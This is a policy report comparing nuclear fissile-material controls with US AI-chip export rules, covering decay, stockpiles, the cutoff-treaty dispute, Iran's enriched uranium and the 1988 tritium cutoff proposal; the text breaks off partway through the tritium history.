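# Lasting fissile stockpiles and short-lived AI chips: does hardware turnover make compute easier to control?

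## What do nuclear controls and chip controls try to limit?

Supply-side control limits a capability by restricting who can make, buy or receive the physical things it depends on. For more than half a century, governments have used treaties, inspections and export rules to control fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium at the core of a nuclear bomb. Since 2022 the United States has also restricted exports of AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Fissile material stays usable for decades or longer, whereas AI chips fail or fall behind newer ones within years, and that difference may change what supply-side control can achieve.

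### Fissile material and its inspectors

Fissile material can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Only about 0.7% of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the isotope that does so readily; nearly all the rest are uranium-238. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, usually by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it through stages of centrifuges that each increase the concentration slightly. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%. Uranium enriched to 20% or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapon designers generally want about 90%. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, but it forms when uranium absorbs neutrons inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant can then separate it from the spent fuel (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Fissile Materials Basics*). Both materials can also fuel reactors that generate electricity or produce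 medical isotopes (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation).

Nuclear controls came to center on material because the plants that produce it are large, costly and specialized. Nuclear Monitor (2008), a campaign group's newsletter, called producing plutonium and HEU the most difficult step in making nuclear weapons. It was reporting on the *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts. Design knowledge spreads far more easily, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points to historical cases in which access to weapon-design information was not enough for proliferation. The quantities of material that matter are small. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium, or HEU containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly the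 amount from which a state might make a first weapon.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, built a legal system around this. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which promise not to help others get such weapons and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons, keeps the right to civilian nuclear technology and accepts safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Each of these states declares what nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors check the records, measure and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved it between visits. Their first verified count serves as a baseline for later ones. The system has gaps. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, North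 Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and the five nuclear-weapon states are not obliged to open their military stocks to inspection. The IAEA also has no legal authority over how states protect material from theft, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

### AI chips and the case for controlling them

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numerical settings, called weights, until its outputs improve. To run the finished model, a computer passes new data through those weights. Training and running a model both require enormous amounts of simple arithmetic, and an AI chip can do many of the calculations at once. The most common AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia first developed for computer games. Few companies can manufacture such chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and the chips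 also need specialized high-bandwidth memory, which is in short supply.

Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading AI chips. AMD is its main rival in GPUs, while Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers. All four rely chiefly on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC in turn relies on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the data-center GPU market above 90%, and TSMC's share of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips at about 90%, with Samsung making the rest. These figures date from 2020 to 2023, and the Nvidia figure excludes custom chips like Google's.

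Sastry and colleagues argue that compute (the computing power available for training or running AI models) is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people because it has this narrow supply chain and is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

Training a leading model is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in a large data center that needs a lot of power and cooling. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Satellite images can reveal most buildings of this size, but not what the computers inside are working on, and an owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site.

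The paper calls chips excludable because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip also has finite capacity, so one user's computation displaces another's. By contrast, anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost. Chips are also quantifiable. Inspectors can count them and use each model's measurable speed, memory and connection bandwidth to work out what a data center can do.

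Some steps in the chip supply chain have only one company, while each dual-use good on the control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This concentration makes compute look easier to govern than nuclear technology, at least as long as would-be competitors don't catch up.

None of the four properties concerns how long a chip lasts. The paper also compares compute with uranium, and some of the differences it finds matter for any argument about durability. A chip is closer to a centrifuge than to uranium, because it processes material, in this case data. Chips are not radioactive, so border officers cannot find them with the detectors they use for nuclear material. Trained models can also spread in a way that has no nuclear parallel. Once someone releases or steals a model's weights, others can run it with much less compute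 than the training took. Chip controls do little about a model already in circulation, however quickly the chips that trained it wear out.

### US chip export rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, requires a license to export advanced AI chips to China (including Hong Kong) and other countries under a US arms embargo. For the most powerful chips, it presumes that it will deny the license. This presumption also covers companies whose headquarters or parent company is in those countries, wherever the chips would go.

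On January 15, 2026, the United States eased its license review for exports of slightly older chips to China and Macau. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications case by case if a chip has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States.

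A second change, in force since November 19, 2026, covers renting computing power. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing time over a network did not count as an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore lawfully use the same chip in a data center abroad. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. Nuclear controls have never needed an equivalent because plutonium cannot be used remotely.

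According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. An H200 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards. The requirement also applies when a data center changes its use after the original export. Operators that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

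The same rule extends license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered companies. It also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce since May of that year.

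Permission to sell has not led to steady sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. By then, Beijing had restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting its approval. Chinese policy has therefore recently limited sales of this chip at least as much as American policy has.

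Congress may pass more export-control laws. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) lists bills that would give Congress more oversight of exports, require location trackers on some chips and restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026) reported on December 5 that the Republican chairs of two House committees want export-control legislation before the end of the year. As of that report, Congress had not passed it.

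Nuclear safeguards are based on a threshold, the few kilograms of fissile material a state needs for a bomb. The American chip controls have no agreed threshold, and their stated purpose is relative. The January rule's conditions are meant partly to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Sastry and colleagues suggest that, because algorithms and hardware keep improving, compute controls may delay an actor from reaching a given capability but not prevent it. By that standard, a temporary shortage of chips could count as success, whereas a temporary shortage of plutonium is worth much less if the state already has enough for a weapon.

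### Stocks, flows and three kinds of aging

A stock is the amount of something that exists at a given moment, and a flow is the amount added or lost per year. If a taxi company starts the year with a stock of 100 cars, buys 20 and scraps 15, it ends the year with 105.

Cars in a taxi fleet can wear out, become obsolete or depreciate, and these are easy to confuse. Wear removes a car from the fleet, as when its engine fails and the repair costs more than the car is worth. Obsolescence leaves the car in working order but reduces what it earns. If a competitor buys electric taxis that cost half as much per mile to run, the company may retire its old car early or keep it for busy nights. Depreciation is the fall in the car's value over time, or the yearly charge that records this fall in the company's accounts. If the accountant spreads the purchase price over five years, the car is worth nothing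 on paper in year six, whether it still carries passengers or has been a wreck since year two.

Now suppose the company can't buy any more cars. Its fleet shrinks as cars wear out. Obsolescence doesn't shrink the fleet, but it hurts the company if competitors can still buy new models. The accountant's depreciation schedule doesn't affect how many taxis are on the road. When someone says an AI chip "lasts five years", they could mean wear, obsolescence or depreciation, and each has different implications for control.

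Export rules mainly limit flows. The January cap applies to total chips shipped, without subtracting chips that later fail, though the November rule also covers some of the existing stock through its data center threshold. A production cutoff is an agreement or policy that ends new production but leaves existing stocks in place, so it would limit only flow. How much such measures achieve depends on what happens to the stock afterwards. If plutonium and HEU remain usable long after the last plant closes, while a fleet of AI chips needs constant replacement to keep its size and competitive standing, does control over new supply give governments a power over AI that they never had over nuclear weapons?

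## Why does stopping production not remove plutonium and enriched uranium?

Ending production shrinks a stockpile only if the existing material decays quickly or its owner gets rid of it. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium decay far too slowly, so governments that want smaller stockpiles have to decide how much to give up, find a way to make it unusable, and convince others that they have not kept more than they admit.

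### Half-lives

Stopping production leaves existing plutonium and enriched uranium in place, and both decay very slowly. The half-life of a radioactive isotope is the time in which half its atoms decay. It is about 24,100 years for plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons plutonium, and about 704 million years for uranium-235. After t years, the fraction of an isotope that remains is 2^(−t/T), where T is its half-life. Plutonium-239 therefore loses about 0.14% in 50 years and takes about 3,700 years to lose a tenth. Uranium-235 loses about one part in a million over a thousand years. Plutonium-239 decays into uranium-235, which can also be used in weapons.

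Reactors can produce plutonium much faster than it decays. *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Process* (Podvig, 2024), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, put Pakistan's plutonium at about 500 kilograms and estimated that the country's four production reactors could add as much as 40 kilograms a year. Decay removes about 14 grams a year from a stock of that size.

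One plutonium isotope, plutonium-241, mostly decays within a human lifetime. It has a half-life of about 14 years and turns into americium-241, which emits gamma rays. Weapons plutonium contains very little plutonium-241, but it can make up a tenth or more of the plutonium in spent fuel from power reactors. After 30 years in storage, more than three-quarters of it has decayed. Workers then need more shielding to handle the material, which is also poorer reactor fuel because americium absorbs neutrons. A chemical plant can remove the americium. The plutonium-239 remains, so an ageing civil stock still needs guarding even though it is harder to use.

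### How plutonium ages inside weapons

Slow decay could still ruin a weapon if it damaged the metal. A decaying plutonium atom emits an alpha particle, which becomes a helium atom, and the helium collects in tiny bubbles. The uranium atom left behind recoils and knocks thousands of its neighbors out of place. Most return within a fraction of a second, but some damage remains. Weapon scientists worried that after some decades the metal might suddenly swell or weaken.

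*Plutonium at 150 years* (Heller, 2012) describes how chemists at Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, studied how plutonium ages. They compared plutonium up to 50 years old with samples containing an added isotope that decays faster, which made damage build up 16 times as quickly. The oldest of these samples had reached the equivalent of 150 years. The metal had become stronger and more brittle, and the measurements pointed to an expansion of about 0.25% per century, but the chemists found no sign of sudden swelling. Because artificial aging is an imperfect substitute for time, the laboratory planned to keep testing naturally aged samples too.

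The US government has asked more than once how long its pits, the plutonium cores of its weapons, will last. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, gave the first public answer in *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006). Its laboratories estimated that most pits have a minimum lifetime of at least 85 years. JASON, an independent panel of scientists that advises the government, reviewed the work and estimated a minimum lifetime of at least 100 years for most types.

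JASON sounded less comfortable in 2019. In a letter that NNSA (2020) forwarded to Congress, the panel saw no impending problem but thought the laboratories had given aging research too little priority. It also urged the government to resume making pits as soon as possible. By then experiments had detected some changes with age. In *Plutonium Aging* (2026), its first full study in two decades, JASON concluded in March that the plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes so far do not cast doubt on current performance. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that the NNSA released only an unclassified summary, in August. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether some weapon types have much less time left than others.

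Even the lower estimates of pit lifetime understate how long the plutonium lasts. A pit reaches the end of its life when aging reduces the performance margin of its particular weapon too much, but a factory can still purify and recast the plutonium. American plans depend on this reuse because the country shut its last plutonium-production reactors long ago, and Congress has required the NNSA to be able to make 80 pits a year. Replacing pits is expensive. Liang reports a provisional estimate of $25 billion for just one of the two planned factories. Other parts of a warhead, such as its explosives and tritium, don't last as long as the plutonium.

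### Who holds the material

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) estimates world stocks every year from government declarations and what outsiders know about past production. Its *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU), excluding HEU already used in reactors, and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU was in weapons or available for them. About 140 tonnes of the plutonium was available for weapons, and the other 430 tonnes came from civilian programs or was under a pledge against military use. By inspectors' benchmark of 8 kilograms per weapon, 140 tonnes of plutonium would be enough for about 17,500 weapons.

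The table combines Podvig's estimates for 2023, in tonnes, with what Podvig and IPFM report about production.

| State | HEU available for weapons | Plutonium available for weapons | All separated plutonium | Production for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 | 88 | 193 | Stopped |
| United States | 361 | 38.4 | 87.6 | Stopped |
| France | 25 | 6 | 98 | Stopped |
| Britain | 22 | 3.2 | 119.6 | Stopped |
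| China | 14 | 2.9 | 3 | Stopped, but no announced moratorium |
| Pakistan | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Plutonium and HEU |
| India | none | 0.7 | 10 | Plutonium |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Uncertain |
| North Korea | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Both programs appear active |

The first five states in the table stopped producing for weapons between the late 1980s and the early 1990s. More than 30 years later, they hold about 99% of the material available for weapons. A treaty that ended all production would therefore leave almost the entire military stock in place, and a state can build new weapons from what it has. France has dismantled the plants that made its weapons material and showed the sites to foreign observers in 2009. But the French government has said it will use material from warheads it retired in the 1990s to make new warheads as necessary, IPFM reports.

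Some of the closures are also easier to reverse than the French one. Russia converted part of its production complex to civilian work, and in 2012 it started making HEU again, this time to fuel breeder reactors and some civilian ships. China has been building enrichment and reprocessing plants, apparently for nuclear power, most of them not under international inspection. The United States, by contrast, has no plant that could make new weapons material.

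The civilian plutonium stock is still growing. The states that publish yearly figures declared about 379 tonnes as of the end of 2024, roughly 5 tonnes more than a year earlier, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). Only about 146 tonnes was under international safeguards.

### The dispute over a cutoff treaty

In December 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons. The job went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whose 65 members decide by consensus. A Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, spent more than a year looking for a mandate that all of them could accept. In *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations*, Shannon (1995) explained that some delegations wanted to discuss only future production, others wanted to include past production, and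 a third group also wanted to cover how states manage the material they have. The agreed mandate calls for a treaty "banning the production of fissile material" and does not mention stocks. Shannon won consensus by recording that any delegation could still raise the issue of stocks once talks began.

This allowed everyone to agree in 1995 without settling whether a treaty would cover existing stocks. Most nuclear-armed states, including India, want a treaty that excludes them, according to EastWest Institute's *Pakistan's Stance on Fissile Material*. Pakistan insists on including them, with support from several other members, mostly developing countries. The Conference works by consensus, so one member can block it. IPFM's *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014) describes how Pakistan did so by withholding its support for the yearly program of work.

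Supporters of a simple cutoff argue that it would cap the growth of arsenals and bring inspectors into production plants in India, Pakistan and Israel. They say disarmament could follow separately, probably through agreements between the states with the largest stocks, and that a treaty covering both would be much harder to negotiate. Critics reply that the Non-Proliferation Treaty also left disarmament for later, and that states without nuclear weapons have had little influence over it since.

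Pakistan's own objection is about India. Mian and Nayyar, two physicists who have written on the dispute, quote a Pakistani ambassador's refusal to "freeze inequality" between the two countries, as Mian and Nayyar put it in their account of the early talks. Pakistan's *Elements of a Fissile Material Treaty (FMT)* (2015) says that a cutoff would be "cost-free" for states that already have more material than they need. The paper also sets out what Pakistan would accept instead:

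- Material inside deployed warheads, or in stored warhead components, would stay outside the treaty.
- States would reduce the rest of their military reserves through mutual and balanced cuts, regionally or worldwide.
- Material from retired warheads, along with surplus, naval and civilian stocks, would come under inspection so that nobody could turn it into weapons.

Whether India or Pakistan has the larger stockpile depends on what one counts. By Podvig's figures, Pakistan is ahead in material available for weapons, with 0.5 tonnes of plutonium and about 5 tonnes of HEU, while India has 0.7 tonnes of plutonium and no comparable stock of weapons HEU. India is ahead only if one adds its other plutonium, some 9 tonnes from power reactors, and the HEU it makes for naval reactors. Podvig considers it unlikely that India would put the power-reactor plutonium directly into weapons, but India could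 use it to fuel a breeder reactor that makes weapons-grade plutonium. Pakistani planners have some reason to worry about uninspected material. They also gain from delay, because their own reactors keep running while the Conference is deadlocked.

Podvig thinks the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Unless a treaty required states to eliminate all military stocks by a fixed date, each state would still choose which material to give up, either alone or in a disarmament deal with others. A treaty could add a standing procedure for destroying that material under inspection. It will need a similar procedure anyway, because inspectors must track any new material made for reactors or submarines. Podvig also suggests that inspectors could monitor India's power-reactor plutonium to keep it out of weapons while leaving India free to use it as fuel. This might address Pakistan's narrower complaint,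 but it would do little to meet its demand for balanced cuts.

The dispute has not moved much since. In a statement at the UN in late 2025, Pakistan called a treaty limited to future production a "non-starter" and said that the Shannon mandate had outlived its usefulness. It also put existing stocks at "thousands of tons", an exaggeration, since the world has about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and plutonium available for weapons. China is another obstacle. *Strat View 2026* (2026), published by the Pakistani think tank CISS, reports that the American representative complained at the Conference's 2026 session that China was the only one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states without a moratorium. Pakistan held the last presidency of that session, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Pakistan assumes Presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament* (2026), and was therefore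 responsible for steering the annual report.

### What removal takes

HEU is easier to dispose of than plutonium because it can be diluted with natural uranium. Blending 1 kilogram of 90% HEU with about 26 kilograms of natural uranium produces 27 kilograms of 4% enriched uranium, which can fuel a power reactor. Turning this fuel back into weapons material would require enriching it again, and once a reactor has used it, most of the uranium-235 is gone.

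After the Cold War, Russia eliminated about 500 tonnes of HEU from its weapons program in this way, and the United States bought the resulting fuel for its power plants. That is nearly half as much HEU as all the world's weapons programs have available today. The United States also eliminated or converted about 163 tonnes of its own. The deal with Russia did not depend on goodwill alone, because the United States got fuel and Russia got money for material it no longer needed. It also avoided the hardest question in the cutoff dispute, since Russia never had to declare its total HEU stock. But, as Podvig points out, each government decides for itself what counts as surplus. Russia still has about 672 tonnes available for weapons.

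Enriched uranium can be diluted with natural uranium, but plutonium has no equivalent. Mixing weapons plutonium with plutonium from power reactors does not make it safe, because bombs can use both. If it is mixed with other elements, a chemical plant can separate it again. To dispose of it, the owner has to burn it in a reactor, or lock it into a form that makes recovery difficult and then bury it. Both methods usually cost more than the material is worth.

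The United States and Russia each identified about 50 tonnes of plutonium as surplus, and under their Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement of 2010 each promised to eliminate 34 tonnes. Together, that is enough for about 8,500 weapons by the inspectors' measure. Russia suspended its part in 2016 and formally left the agreement in October 2025. It has kept fueling its breeder reactors with civilian plutonium instead of the weapons-grade material planned under the agreement. The United States ended its program to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium in May 2025, when it decided to offer the material to industry instead. An earlier project with the IAEA to place surplus material under safeguards ended in 2002 with its procedures worked out, but neither country had submitted any material.

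The failure may also increase the amount of plutonium available for weapons. IPFM's estimates for the beginning of 2025 count 25 tonnes of Russian weapons plutonium as unavailable because of a pledge under the 2010 agreement. If Russia dropped that pledge, its plutonium available for weapons would rise from about 88 tonnes to 113 without any new production.

Britain has the largest civilian plutonium stock, 116.8 tonnes at the beginning of 2025, which is more than four-fifths of the amount available to all the world's weapons programs. Britain no longer has a plant that can separate plutonium from spent fuel, so it has stopped adding to the stock, but the stock is about as large as it was two years earlier. The material came mostly from power reactors, and its plutonium-241 decays into americium, which makes it less attractive as fuel each year, but the security problem does not shrink at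 the same rate. IPFM's itemized total for plutonium under international safeguards or monitoring does not include the British stock, so other governments largely have to rely on Britain's own declarations.

### Why nobody has a full count

An agreement to cut stocks needs a baseline, because a promise to destroy 10 tonnes means little if nobody knows whether the state started with 50 or 60. Only the United States and Britain have published accounts of their military holdings. Podvig warns that estimates of the stocks held by states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty are very uncertain.

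It is also easier for a state to publish an account of its stockpile than to prove that the account is correct. Much of the material is inside weapons, and no government will let foreign inspectors examine those closely. Even plutonium that a state has declared surplus may still be in weapon components whose shape is secret, as most of the American surplus is. To get around this, Podvig and others have proposed "deferred verification", in which a state would declare its sensitive stock separately from the rest, and inspectors would not need access to that stock while it remained in the weapons program. The state could make the declaration at once, but full confidence in it would take much longer.

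Even the owners do not know exactly how much they have. Plutonium sticks to pipes and filters, ends up in waste and is hard to measure precisely, particularly in plants that rushed production early in the Cold War. Accountants can estimate how much a reactor made from its operating records, but the estimate rarely matches what is in the vault. An error of 1% in Russia's 193 tonnes of separated plutonium would be almost 2 tonnes, enough for about 240 weapons by the inspectors' measure. In its 2015 paper, Pakistan asked the nuclear-armed states to account for such missing material as part of any treaty.

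A method called nuclear archaeology could narrow the gap. Neutrons leave lasting traces in the permanent parts of a reactor. Inspectors could measure these traces to estimate how much plutonium the reactor made over its life, then compare the estimate with the owner's records. However, the measurement would not show where the plutonium is now, and it becomes impossible once someone has dismantled the relevant parts. Because the material lasts so long, a gap in the records from the 1950s still matters today, whereas an undercount of AI chips would matter less as the missing chips wore out.

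Outsiders are also losing information about nuclear materials and weapons. China has not reported its civilian plutonium since 2017, shortly after it began running its first civilian reprocessing plant. This has raised questions about the purpose of its new breeder reactors. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, finds that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming more secretive about their arsenals. The last treaty that required the United States and Russia to exchange data on their deployed strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

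### Iran's uranium after the June 2025 strikes

Iran shows that a stockpile can still matter after its owner has lost most of the plants that made it. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% before Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. That uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. If Iran enriched it further, it would be enough for about 10 weapons, at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 each.

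Enriching uranium to 60% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%. Natural uranium contains about 8,300 atoms of uranium-238 for every 60 atoms of uranium-235. At 60% enrichment, only 40 of those 8,300 are left, and at 90%, about 7. The material therefore stays enriched, and the years of work don't have to be repeated, even if the centrifuges that made it no longer exist.

The 12-day bombing campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Iranian officials have said that the damage ended enrichment, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. If so, the strikes forced a production cutoff. But Dawn reports that the IAEA and Western governments believe most of Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium survived, much of it in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In July 2026, American officials said that more than 900 pounds (over 400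 kilograms) lay under the rubble of the bombed sites, according to i24NEWS's *US says no Iran deal without enriched uranium handover* (2026).

Nobody outside Iran has been able to check. In September 2025, Iran agreed with the IAEA on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites, but it never carried out the agreement and formally ended it after the agency's board passed a critical resolution that November. By June 2026 the agency had no information on the stockpile and said it could not carry out its safeguards duties, according to Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). Shafaq News reported that three months of renewed war in 2026 had not significantly changed the agency's overall assessment of the program. Before June 2025, inspectors could estimate Iran's stock of 60% uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, but the strikes have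 left them relying on that old estimate.

Destroying the plants still set Iran back, because it would need working centrifuges to go from 60% to 90% and would have to dig out any uranium that is buried. But it would need far fewer centrifuges than if it started with natural uranium, so a single surviving or hidden plant matters more. One candidate is an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on June 12, 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA told its members on November 13, 2026 that it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

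Diplomats have been discussing the two ways to remove Iran's stock, diluting it or shipping it out. In June 2026 American officials said that Iran had agreed to dilute its uranium under a peace deal, with the mechanism still to be discussed, according to AFP's *US says Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal*. By July they were insisting on a handover. In November the Russian state outlet Sputnik, citing the broadcaster Al Arabiya, reported in *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) that the two countries might be close to a preliminary agreement to limit enrichment in Iran to 3.67%. The report is thin evidence that a deal was near, but such a cap would restrict only future enrichment. Unless the deal also covered the existing stock, Iran would keep the uranium it had already enriched to 60%. On November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still demanding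 that Iran let inspectors back in, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Until inspectors return, nobody can verify how much uranium there is to dilute or hand over.

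## Has decay ever been used as a tool of nuclear arms control?

No treaty has relied on radioactive decay to shrink nuclear arsenals, but in 1988 a group of American experts proposed one. Their proposal relied on tritium, a form of hydrogen that many nuclear weapons need and that decays about 2,000 times as fast as plutonium-239. The United States then made no tritium for 15 years, although it had not planned the pause and had no agreement with the Soviet Union to stop production.

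### Why warheads need fresh tritium

Tritium increases a warhead's explosive power. It has a half-life of 12.3 years, so a stock loses about 5.5% a year as its atoms turn into helium. A quarter is gone after 5 years and about 94% after 50, whereas a stock of weapons plutonium hardly shrinks in that time.

Tritium is too rare in nature to collect, so governments make it by exposing lithium to neutrons in a reactor. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010), maintenance crews periodically remove the tritium containers from each American warhead and send them to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Workers there recover the tritium that has not decayed, refill the containers and return them.

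The true figures are classified, but IEER, an American research institute, once estimated that an arsenal of about 10,000 warheads needed only 2.2 kilograms of tritium a year to offset decay.

### The 1988 proposal

In 1988 the United States had three working reactors that could make tritium for weapons, all at Savannah River and all more than 30 years old. By the end of that summer, safety and operating problems had shut down all three. By October, fears of a kind of unilateral disarmament had come up in Congress and in a presidential debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tritium Supply Called Enough for Defense Needs*.

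J. Carson Mark, a former director of the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, saw an opportunity in the shutdown. He published an article in *Science* with Thomas Davies, Milton Hoenig and Paul Leventhal on tritium as a "forcing function" in arms talks. That December, supporters and critics debated it at a workshop. The proceedings appeared as *The Tritium factor* (1989), from the Nuclear Control Institute and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

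Under the proposal, the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop making tritium. Decay would then remove 5.5% of each side's supply every year. Each could top up its warheads from reserves for a while, but after that it would have to take tritium out of some warheads to keep others working. The two governments could therefore agree to cut their arsenals at the rate the tritium decayed. Delaying the talks would not preserve the arsenals, because the tritium would keep decaying. Mark called this a "built-in deadline" (Smith, 1989, *Groups Urge Nuclear Arms Control By Limiting Production of Materials*, *Washington Post*). The Nuclear Control Institute estimated that the two countries would have to retire up to half of 25,000 warheads.

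Suppose a country has 10,000 identical warheads and just enough tritium for them. If tritium production stops, it can supply about 7,500 warheads after 5 years, 5,000 after 12.3 years and 2,500 after 24.6 years. If it starts with a third more tritium than it needs, it can put off the first cut for 5 years. If it halves its arsenal for some other reason and keeps the tritium, it can put off further cuts for 12.3 years.

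Other campaigners wanted a ban on producing plutonium and HEU instead. Energy Department officials acknowledged that the United States already had enough plutonium for thousands of new weapons, so the ban would have had little immediate effect on its arsenal. A tritium halt would have begun to affect the arsenal within a few years, which appealed to its supporters but also led to more resistance.

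### Objections from both sides

Some supporters of arms control also resisted. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and the Federation of American Scientists backed the plutonium ban but opposed a tritium cutoff because it might affect the two arsenals unequally. Tritium decays at the same rate everywhere, but a country with a larger reserve, or with warheads that need less of it, would run short later. Americans knew little about the Soviet position. According to Smith, a Los Alamos report described the Soviet production reactors as obsolete and unsafe, but some intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union could use civilian reactors instead, and some believed it had begun building a new military plant in the Urals.

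Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory expected governments to cheat or redesign their weapons. A government could secretly make small amounts of tritium in reactors that generated electricity or powered ships. This was a serious worry because a few kilograms a year could sustain thousands of warheads. A government could also design weapons that used little or no tritium, which was more practical then than it would be now because both countries were still testing nuclear weapons.

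Linton Brooks, on the staff of the National Security Council, called the idea "a technical solution to a political problem" and objected that it would force cuts whether or not they made the country safer. Supporters could answer that the deadline was supposed to push governments toward a political agreement. But the deadline would itself have depended on an agreement to stop production, which either government could have abandoned once the shortage began to cause problems.

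### How the United States went without production

In October 1988 officials expected the existing tritium supply to last at least until 1990. They could stretch it by refilling warheads only partly, taking tritium from older weapons, or buying some from Britain, France or Canada. By February 1989 the official in charge of weapons production, Troy Wade, was telling the Senate that the need to restart the reactors was "becoming critical", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Official Calls Tritium Supply Stretchable*. Wade warned that the arsenal might suffer if no reactor restarted that year.

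None of the reactors returned to production. The Energy Department spent about $1.7 billion trying to revive one, the K reactor, before giving up in 1993. It also spent almost $900 million designing two replacements that it never built. Even so, the date at which the country was expected to need new tritium moved from 2000 to 2005 and then to 2012, according to the American Institute of Physics' *As Arms Race Ends, DOE Pulls Plug on Tritium Production* (1993).

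The main reason was that the arsenal was shrinking. Rezendes explained in *Nuclear Materials*, GAO's March 1991 testimony to a House panel, that each retired warhead returned its tritium to the supply and no longer needed refilling. Some retirements followed from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and others from the withdrawal of weapons from Germany after reunification.

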